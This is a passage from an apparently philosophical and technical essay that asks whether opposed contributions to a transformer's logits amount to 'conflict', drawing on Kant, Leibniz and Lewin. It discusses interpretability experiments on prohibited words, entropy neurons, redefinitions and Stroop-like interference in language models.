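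Kant also distinguished a mere lack from a privation. A ship may be still because there is no wind or because two equal, opposing winds hold it in place. Similarly, the margin between two words' logits may be zero because no component contributes to it or because large contributions cancel.

Kant went further and held that nothing positive ever passes away unless an opposing cause cancels it. He applied this to minds as well as bodies, citing the effort it takes to banish a sorrowful thought. The principle is doubtful for minds, since many thoughts seem simply to fade, but it is true of a residual stream, where nothing decays. If we ignore changes in the normalisation scale, once a component has added 4 to the logit margin of "Paris" over "unknown", the running margin can fall only if a later component contributes negatively to it. The principle fails for probabilities, because the probability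 of "Paris" can fall when a component only raises another word's logit.

### The will as a sum of tendencies

Several decades before Kant's essay, Leibniz used the word "conflict" for something close to a sum. His *New Essays on Human Understanding* is a dialogue responding to John Locke's philosophy, in which the character Theophilus speaks for Leibniz. Theophilus holds that many perceptions and inclinations combine to produce a volition, which "is the result of the conflict amongst them".

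Locke's spokesman says that the most pressing uneasiness usually determines the will. Theophilus replies that this uneasiness may be stronger than each of those opposing it and still be outweighed by all of them together. In the Llama-2 experiment on forbidden facts, the prohibition likewise worked through many components that were each weak on their own.

Roinila (2016), in *The Battle of the Endeavors*, describes Leibniz's account as a "vectorial model", in which each inclination is an arrow and the final volition is a compromise that includes every good in reduced form. Leibniz applied the same account to God, whose final will results from a conflict among all his particular wills. Leibniz presumably didn't picture God as torn, so his sense of "conflict" doesn't seem to require strain or struggle, and conflict in this sense is common in transformers.

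A language model can't emit a compromise between two words, so another of Leibniz's images suits it better. In a passage from the *Theodicy* that Roinila quotes, Leibniz compares the soul to air compressed in a glass vessel. The air presses on every part of the glass but breaks out only at the weakest point.

Leibniz also says that the mind can set its inclinations against one another in stages, just as someone running a meeting can order the votes so that a favoured faction wins. A plain sum is the same in any order, so it leaves this out. Order matters in a transformer because later components read what earlier ones have written.

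According to *Striving Possibles and Leibniz's Cognitivist Theory of Volition*, Leibniz identified each volition with a belief that something is good or bad to some degree. His God weighs the goodness of possible things, and this weighing has causal relevance even for the things God doesn't create. On this reading, the same process can be both a conflict and a weighing of evidence, so the second and third views of opposed contributions don't exclude each other.

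### Equal strength and tension

The psychologist Kurt Lewin (1946), in a chapter of *Field Theory in Social Science*, defined a conflict as a situation in which the forces on a person are "opposite in direction and about equal in strength", so opposition alone is not enough. In one of his examples, a three-year-old tries to seize a toy swan from the waves at the seashore. The swan attracts her from far off, while the waves repel her only at close range, so the two forces balance at some distance from the water. Children in this situation waver around that point until circumstances change or they make a decision.

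The requirement of equal strength excludes many cases that Leibniz would include. In the sentences about Mary and John, the two suppression heads in Pythia-410M oppose the right name, but they remove only about a fifth of the margin it would otherwise have, which is much too little for a conflict in Lewin's sense. The toy example comes closer, with 4 on one side and 3 on the other.

Lewin also states the third condition most clearly. Two equal and opposing forces have a net force of zero however strong they are, so strong and weak conflicts should have the same effect on where a person goes. But the person's emotional tension grows with the strength of the opposing forces, so their state is different. In one study, Barker, Dembo and Lewin found that more intense frustration made young children show negative emotion more often and play less constructively.

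Two threats give a person a reason to avoid both options, unlike two attractions. A child who has to choose between a disagreeable task and a punishment may run away from home if the adults leave a way out, whereas a child choosing between a picnic and a game with friends will try to get both. Logits have a similar asymmetry. If one component lowers the logit for "Paris" and another lowers the logit for "Lutetia", together they make every other word in the vocabulary more probable.

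Lewin calls a force on a child "induced" when it comes from another person's wishes. A child whose own wish opposes an induced force has an extra way out, which is to undermine the other person's power. Researchers who watched nursery school children at meals found that such conflicts tended to lead to fights. The sum in a transformer treats induced forces and others alike, since a contribution of −3 has the same effect on a logit whether it comes from a user's prohibition or from a rule of grammar.

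### Whether strengths are comparable

Lewin's definition needs a common measure of strength. We can compare gravity with air resistance because we measure both in newtons, but it is much less clear what unit would measure both a child's wish for the swan and her fear of the waves. If we judge strength by what she finally does, then "the stronger force won" is true by definition, which was Reid's complaint about motives. Massin notes that people have applied the composition of forces to desires, moral duties and even colours, but Roinila mentions that Bertrand Russell and others were sceptical of extending physical forces beyond physics.

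Lewin looked for independent signs of strength, such as persistence and speed. In an experiment by Fajans, children tried longer to reach a goal when it was closer. Lewin points out that nearness may strengthen the attraction, or children may just see sooner that a distant goal is out of reach. Rats in some experiments ran faster as they approached a goal, but nursery school children who pulled a marble towards themselves showed no consistent change in speed. Such measures are hard to combine into a single scale.

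Leibniz recognised a related problem, that an outcome's probability and its goodness are different kinds of quantity and so can't be compared directly. Roinila explains that Leibniz solved this by multiplying them to get an expected value. This doesn't help with two desires that have no common unit.

The objection is serious for minds but much weaker for logits. Every component writes to the same stream, so we can measure in nats what each one adds to a given margin. We can also measure one component's contribution before we know what the others add up to, which avoids the circularity. But this scale measures only effects on the output, so it doesn't support the claim that the recall part wants "Paris" more than the suppression part wants to avoid it.

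### Five plain cases

These conditions are easier to judge in cases where we know how the parts work:

| | Incompatible results | Each would act alone | Trace | Sides affect each other | Regulation or stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tug of war | Yes | Yes | Taut rope | Yes | Both teams want to win |
| Heater and cooler in one room | Yes | Yes | Wasted electricity | If they have thermostats | Thermostats regulate |
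| Split committee | Yes | Yes | If someone records the tally | If members debate | Members care about the result |
| Average of two forecasts | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two language models with added logits | Yes | Yes | No | Not within one token | No |

A heater and a cooler of equal power can leave a room at the temperature it would have with both switched off, even though both are using electricity. Suppose each has its own thermostat, with the heater set to keep the room above 24° and the cooler set to keep it below 20°. Each machine then makes the other run more. We would naturally say they are fighting each other, although neither cares about the temperature.

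The fourth condition isn't necessary either. Members of a committee that votes by secret ballot without debate don't influence one another, but they may still be bitterly divided.

It would be strange to describe averaging two forecasts as a conflict, even when the forecasters disagree. If one gives a 70% chance of rain and the other gives 20%, the average is 45%, exactly as if both had said 45%. This case meets the first two conditions and none of the other three, so for most people the first two are probably not enough to make a sum a conflict, though no single one of the other three seems to be required.

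The fifth case is the closest to a transformer. Suppose two companies train separate language models with the same three-token vocabulary. Given the question about France, the first model produces logits of (4, 0, 0) for "Paris", "Lutetia" and "unknown", which alone would give "Paris" a probability of 0.965. The second produces (−3, 2, 0), which alone would give "Paris" 0.006. A short program adds the logits and applies softmax. The total is (1, 2, 0), so "Paris" gets 0.245, the same as in the original example.

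Here the two models are clearly distinct sources. They may run on different computers, and either could answer the question without the other. But the program adds their logits just as a transformer adds its components' contributions, and neither model has access to the other's calculation. They affect each other only after the program has chosen a token, because that token is then added to the text both models receive.

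If we say that these models conflict, we are treating the first two conditions as sufficient, and we should also say that any components of a single transformer that meet them conflict. If we say that the models merely disagree, then finding two separate mechanisms inside a transformer wouldn't show that the mechanisms conflict. Researchers who support the rival-mechanisms view have mostly worked on finding separate mechanisms, so how we describe this case affects whether their findings show conflict.

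Whether two models conflict should not depend on whether they are built as one transformer or two, because both arrangements can perform the same calculations. An engineer could combine two models of equal depth into one network with a wider residual stream. One model's components would read and write only the first half of the stream and the other's only the second half, with separate normalisation for each half.

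### What a single transformer meets

A transformer's components easily meet the first condition, because the model can emit only one token at a time and different components often raise the logits of different tokens. Whether they meet the second and fourth depends on which components we consider. There is little evidence so far that they meet the third. There is some evidence of regulation, but none that any component has a stake in the outcome.

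If "conflict" means what Leibniz meant, transformers contain a lot of it. Kant's sense requires evidence of what each part would do without the other. Lewin's requires contributions of similar size and, if we count what he called tension as essential, a trace of the opposition. If the word implies parties with interests of their own, the experiments don't support using it.

Of the copying and suppression heads, only the copying heads meet the second condition. GPT-2 small copies more without the suppression heads, so copying would have its effect alone. But a copy suppression head responds to a prediction that other components have already made, and without one it has little to suppress. These heads therefore largely fail the second part of Fugate's test, which the two separate language models pass much more clearly.

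Parts of a transformer affect one another beyond the final sum. The effect is most clearly mutual inside an attention head, where positions in the text share a fixed total of attention. If a prompt names two different capitals, a head could therefore partly settle the conflict before it produces any output. But two heads don't share a total, so if one attends strongly to "Google", that doesn't reduce the attention available to the other.

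Between components in different layers, influence goes only from earlier to later. This meets the fourth condition if that condition only requires one side to affect the other, but not if it requires mutual influence.

### Neurons that rescale every logit

The final normalisation gives parts another way to affect one another. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons that, like the confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium, act mainly through its divisor. These entropy neurons, in the last MLP block, have unusually large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. (Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.)

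In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost nothing, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these. The neurons' output makes the stream vector longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

Suppose an entropy neuron halves the logits (1, 2, 0) in the example to (0.5, 1, 0). The probability of "Lutetia" falls from 0.665 to 0.506, and that of "Paris" rises from 0.245 to 0.307. "Lutetia" is still the most probable, but the distribution is flatter.

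To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activity and measured the change in GPT-2 small's prediction error, once with the normalisation free to respond and once with its divisor frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with a frozen divisor was only a small fraction of the total. Direct logit attribution largely misses the effect of entropy neurons, which the researchers also found in several other models, including Llama-2-7b.

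To see what activates these neurons, they then gave GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once, so that it could easily predict the second half by copying the first. During the repeat, the model became much more confident, and the activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they stopped one of these neurons from exceeding its average activity in the first half, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

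Induction heads, which continue repeated text, drive this neuron. The researchers disabled such heads by making them attend only to the first token. Disabling one head significantly lowered the neuron's activity, and disabling two more brought it close to its level in the first half. A head that raises the repeated word's lead through the sum can therefore also reduce that lead through the normalisation, by activating this neuron.

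This is a form of regulation, and it seems useful. On ordinary web text, the neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. It doesn't resolve conflicts between components, however, because it shrinks all the margins together and leaves the ranking mostly unchanged. It also can't respond to its own effects as a thermostat does, because the induction heads in layers 5 and 6 have finished before the neuron acts in layer 11. The latents linked to steering resistance in Llama-3.3-70B might regulate other components more directly, but nobody has traced how later components use them.

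Entropy neurons could also supply the trace that Lewin's account requires, if they were more active when strong contributions cancel than when weak ones do. To find out, researchers would need to compare prompts on which a model has the same final margin but different amounts of opposition. The experiment with repeated passages doesn't test this, because it compares confident predictions with less confident ones.

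Regulation can also involve opposed contributions. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second type of neuron, which moves the model's predictions towards or away from the general frequency of tokens. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This makes the model less confident because, on average, it predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. The neuron's contribution offsets those of components that favour common tokens, and so corrects a bias in the total.

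For a part to have a stake in the outcome, the result must be better or worse for that part, which regulation alone does not ensure. Members of a losing tug-of-war team are disappointed, but nothing happens to GPT-2 small's suppression heads when the model writes "Google", and their weights stay fixed while it generates text. Training does change the weights, but it adjusts all of them to improve the same overall score. Unlike a selfish genetic element, an attention head cannot spread at the expense of the whole. Stolfo and colleagues infer that entropy neurons must help the whole model, because their weights have stayed large even though training penalises large weights. A suppression head may likewise survive training because it improves the whole model's predictions, including when it lowers the logit of a word that other heads raise.

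## What failed instructions show about the three views

Suppression may improve a model's predictions overall but still fail on a particular prompt. When a user forbids "Paris" and the model says it anyway, the three views lead us to expect different things inside the network.

If opposed contributions are rival mechanisms, the prohibition produces a push against "Paris" that a stronger push towards it outweighs. Removing the prohibition's effect from the failed run should then make "Paris" more probable. If the contributions are evidence, the prohibition lowers the odds of "Paris" by some factor, but not by enough, because the word was already so probable. The same prohibition should then count about equally against any two words that were equally probable without it. On the deflationary view, the longer prompt produces a different distribution, in which "Paris" may still come first for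 the same reasons as before, and no separate push is required.

### Forbidden words in Qwen2.5-7B

Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that call for a one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" and "The capital of France is ___". Rana kept a prompt only if another language model gave the intended word without having seen it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered each prompt 16 times under an instruction not to use that word, for 40,000 answers in total. The word's baseline probability is its probability without the instruction.

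| Baseline probability of the forbidden word | Prompts | Answers containing the word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

All three views predict this rise, so it doesn't help us choose between them. It also leaves a lot unexplained, since even in the bottom row the prohibition worked more often than not, and prompts with similar baselines had very different failure rates.

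Comparing failures and successes that started from the same baseline is more useful. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the answer contained the forbidden word when the model took the most probable token at each step. This gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes. Where the baseline was at least 0.8, the prohibition lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the word to remain probable.

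For the word's first token, the average probability fell from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes and from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures. By these averages, the prohibition cut the odds about 47-fold in successes but only about two and a half times in failures. This is a problem for the simplest version of the evidence view, because nearly the same sentence had very different effects on words that were almost equally probable without it. The weight of a prohibition might reasonably depend on the question, such as whether it has another good answer, but the view would then need a way to determine that weight in advance.

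### The push for the word and the push against it

Rana used direct logit attribution to find where failures and successes differ. On prompts with a baseline of at least 0.8, the last layer, layer 27, made these average contributions to the forbidden word's logit:

| Layer 27, with the prohibition | Successes | Failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | +9.66 | +12.43 | +2.77 |
| Attention heads | −1.18 | −0.78 | +0.40 |
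| Total | +8.48 | +11.65 | +3.17 |

Attention lowers the word's logit and the MLP block raises it. When the instruction fails, attention lowers it less and the MLP block raises it more. At first sight, this is what the rival-mechanisms view predicts.

But the MLP block accounts for 87% of the difference. Without the prohibition, the two groups of prompts have nearly identical contributions, so the prohibition must have changed what the MLP block writes in at least one of them. Much of the prohibition's effect therefore seems to come from changing how strongly a component supports the word, and less from a separate component opposing it. The MLP block's contribution is also about 8 times the size of attention's in successes and 16 times in failures, far from the near-equal forces that Lewin required for a conflict.

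Rana reports these figures only for the forbidden word's logit, not for its margin over the best permitted answer, so they can't show which answer the layer favoured.

### Removing the prohibition's effect

Rana's patching experiment comes closer to testing the predictions. In 125 failures and 125 successes, Rana replaced one layer's residual stream with that from the run without the prohibition. Through layer 17, the replacement changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01.

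When the instruction succeeded, the replacement raised the probability by at most 0.07 after layer 25, by 0.24 after layer 26 and by 0.38 after layer 27. The last figure is the prohibition's whole effect on these prompts, because layer 27 is the final layer. Even when the stream was free of the prohibition's influence through layer 25, the last two layers could restore most of the suppression, presumably by reading the prohibition from earlier positions in the prompt. Replacing only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so the effect is evidently spread over several components, as in the Llama-2 experiment on forbidden facts.

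When the instruction failed, the same replacement lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15. The rival-mechanisms view predicts an increase, because removing a push against a word, even one that was outweighed, should make the word more probable.

However, the patching sample isn't typical of failures. Rana drew equal numbers of prompts from the five baseline ranges, so prompts with a baseline of at least 0.8 made up about a fifth of the failures in the sample but 70% of all failures. On those prompts, the prohibition usually lowers the word's probability somewhat. Failures with a baseline below 0.2, where the prohibition raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average, also made up about a fifth of the sample but only a tenth of all failures.

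### Failures without an outweighed push

Rana also sorted all the failures by what the prohibition did to the forbidden word's probability. Successes provide a comparison:

| Effect of the prohibition | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the probability by more than 0.1 | 40% | 54% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less | 33% | 33% |
| Raised it | 27% | 13% |

In the top row, the prohibition suppressed the word, but not enough to keep the model from saying it. These failures fit an outweighed push and weak evidence equally well. In the bottom row, naming the word seems to have primed the model to say it. In the remaining third of failures, the prohibition apparently did very little, as we would expect if there was no separate push.

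The middle row is hard to interpret for two reasons. Even a thousandfold cut in the odds can lower the probability of an almost certain word by less than 0.1, which Rana would count as little change. The prohibition also names the word as well as forbidding it. Naming the word could trigger copying while forbidding it triggers suppression, and if the two cancelled, the result would look the same as if neither had happened. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

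Supporters of the rival-mechanisms view can use the same distinction to explain priming. Perhaps the prohibition always pushes against the word but also triggers copying, and in these cases the copying is stronger. That may be right, but the account would fit whether the prohibition raised the word's probability, lowered it or left it unchanged. Supporters of the evidence view can give a similar explanation, because a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again.

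The model's greater attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" does not explain the failures. This pattern suggests that the model overlooked the negation, but it appeared in 93% of successes as well as 90% of failures.

### Forbidden words that stay active

Psychologists have found that people who try not to think of a white bear often end up thinking of one. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* looks for a similar effect using linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, a concept was easiest to detect when the prompt requested it, somewhat harder when the prompt forbade it, and much harder when the prompt omitted it. Yet the model never named a forbidden concept.

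A forbidden concept can remain detectable inside a model that obeys. A network probably has to represent a word to avoid it, and the probes don't show that the representation pushes the model towards saying it. The study didn't intervene on these representations, so it leaves open whether they help the model comply, hinder it, or do neither.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude models to write out a sentence while not thinking about an unrelated word. Most models still represented that word more strongly than other unrelated words. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its ordinary level by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output. In the older Claude 3 models, it was still present in that layer. A concept can therefore be active in the middle of a network without contributing to the logits.

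Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude was told not to think of something, patterns linked to the words "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside the forbidden concept. These patterns could be a sign of monitoring, but their presence doesn't show that they regulate anything.

We need interventions to show opposed effects. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled attention heads one at a time after an instruction not to mention a word. About 27% of the heads had been making the word more probable, about 30% had been making it less probable, and the rest made little difference. Some 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total "rebound", the researchers' term for a forbidden word becoming more probable.

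This is good evidence that heads push in both directions, but weaker evidence that prohibitions backfire. Mann and colleagues' main comparison is between the forbidden word's probability soon after the prohibition and its probability after a long stretch of other text. A recent mention of the word could raise its probability even without a prohibition.

### Words with a new meaning

A redefinition can conflict with a habitual answer without naming it, which avoids part of this difficulty. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. (This is a separate study from the one on forbidden facts in Llama-2.) One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", while the familiar association is "hospital", which appears nowhere in the prompt. A control prompt gives the same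 definition to a word such as "class", which has no strong link to either answer. Wang then measured

interference = margin with the neutral word − margin with the familiar word

where the margin is the log-probability of "forest" minus that of "hospital". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, it was 16.6 nats on average with neutral words and 8.0 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.6 nats. The model still strongly preferred "forest", and someone who read only its answers would not have noticed anything. Average interference was positive in all 11 models, at between 1.3 and 2.7 nats.

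Stronger habits caused more interference, but only slightly more. Wang measured how much each model preferred the familiar answer when the prompt contained no redefinition. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, each extra nat of this preference went with 0.15 to 0.20 nats more interference. The fourth kind, which swaps a word with its opposite (as in "small means big"), showed no clear relation. If the association with "hospital" kept its full strength and the definition merely added a push towards "forest", we would expect the increase to be much closer to one nat. The definition therefore seems to weaken the association itself, much as Rana's prohibition changed how strongly the MLP block supported a word.

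Wang next used activation patching in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using only prompts that redefined a word as its opposite. If a prompt redefines "small" as "big", for example, the right synonym for "small" is "big" and the familiar rival is "tiny". Wang copied the residual stream from the control prompt into the redefinition prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the defined word where it reappears in the question. This restored between 92% and 106% of the lost margin.

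When the new meaning's activation came from a different test item instead, recovery fell in all 142 cases. On average the margin ended up worse than with no patching at all. In Gemma-2-2B, the two patches changed the logits as follows:

| Source of the copied activations | Right answer | Familiar rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three from the same item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| New meaning from a different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |

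The second patch lowered the familiar rival's logit more than the first did, but it lowered the right answer's logit even further, so the difference between them shifted in the rival's favor. Wang concludes that lowering the rival doesn't restore the right answer if the new meaning loses support. This counts against the idea that the right answer is always available and that suppressing a stronger rival is enough to produce it.

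Only the margins are reliable here, because adding a constant to every logit would change the other two columns without changing the probabilities. The patch from another item also usually introduced a different meaning, such as "cold" instead of "big", so the drop in support for "big" is unsurprising. Wang suggests repeating the test with a donor that has the same meaning.

The results raise a different problem for the evidence view. Wang points out that a system that treated a definition as uncertain evidence would blend it with its earlier expectations and could show this kind of interference. But a definition settles what "doctor" means in the document, so it isn't uncertain evidence. The experiments don't test whether models weigh definitions in this way, but if models do, they are weighing something they should accept.

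### Why interference doesn't reveal rivals

Wang modelled the experiment on the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. They are slower and less accurate when the word and the ink colour differ, as when "red" is printed in blue. Many people take this as a clear case of competition between two processes, reading and colour naming.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models a text version of the task, with a written label in place of the ink. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and label agreed to 55.5% when they didn't, while human accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. On conflicting trials, the models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for humans. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, accuracy dropped only about 4 percentage points more than in humans, a difference that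 was not statistically reliable.

Interference of this kind can arise without two rival processes. Suppose a model has a single attention head that puts 70% of its weight on the ink label and 30% on the word, and divides 5 logits between the colours they name in the same proportion. If both are "blue", then "blue" gets all 5 logits, and its probability is 0.987 when "red" and "green" are the only other options. If the ink label is still "blue" but the word is "red", then "blue" gets 3.5 and "red" gets 1.5, and the probability of "blue" falls to 0.858. Answers are less reliable when word and ink disagree, even though only one component contributes and it never lowers any logit.

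In the n-back task, people or language models have to say whether the current letter matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Both make more mistakes when the letter matches one at a nearby but wrong position. Attention could be landing on the wrong letter, or it could be finding the right one while other letters interfere with the decision, and the errors alone can't show which. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) looked inside models from three families and found that on most of the matches they missed, the relevant attention heads were attending to the right letter.

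Psychologists also disagree about what causes the Stroop effect in people. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* argues that failures of selective attention explain it, with no need for a central process that monitors conflict.

People usually do better on a conflicting trial if the previous trial also had a conflict, and some psychologists take this "conflict adaptation" as a sign of such monitoring. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave 13 models pictures of two coloured words and asked for both ink colours. When the second word conflicted with its ink colour, 12 of the 13 gave the correct colour a higher probability if the first word had also conflicted with its own.

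In one of these models, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of internal features that were more active after a conflict. Switching them off raised errors on conflicting second words from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word had no conflict, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when it did. Errors on words without conflict barely changed.

The errors could mean that the features act as a controller that steps in when word and ink disagree. A model that had lost track of the instruction and read the words would make the same errors, because reading gives the right answer whenever word and ink agree. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour, which suggests more general damage. Hu also cautions that a conflicting first word may just make the task clearer.

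### Which predictions held

The strict deflationary prediction, that there is no separate push at all, fails at least for some prompts. Some heads make a forbidden word less probable, and when Qwen successfully avoids the word, its late layers lower the word's logit. The more modest deflationary position fares better because it allows any mixture of positive and negative contributions. It is therefore compatible with a prohibition that works largely by changing how much an MLP block supports a word, although it didn't predict this.

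The rival-mechanisms view predicts that when an instruction fails, it still pushes on the output but is outweighed. This pattern was clear in 40% of Qwen's failures. To explain most of the others, the view needs an additional copying mechanism or a hidden cancellation, and no one has yet measured either in these prompts. The evidence view correctly predicts more failures for more probable words, but the simplest version of that view requires a prohibition to have a stable weight, and it doesn't.

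To test the views properly, researchers would need to measure each head's contribution to the margin between the forbidden word and the best permitted answer, on prompts that forbid the word, mention it in passing or leave it out. Testing larger models would also help. Rana's experiment covers one model with 7 billion parameters and one-word answers, so it can't show what happens when a model drafts an answer and checks it before replying. Wang's patching covers models only up to 2 billion parameters.

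Model size may matter a good deal. Interference in Wang's experiment was somewhat smaller in larger models, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound in the tests by Mann and colleagues. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026), models sorted words under rules that either matched or went against gender stereotypes about careers. Going against the stereotype lowered the rate of correct sorting by 8.6 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.7 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made almost no difference in GPT-5. These three models are closed, so outside researchers can't split their logits into component contributions. The Llama-2 experiment on forbidden facts included an open model with 70 billion parameters, but because of how its prompts were selected, we can learn little from it about how a model of that size fails.
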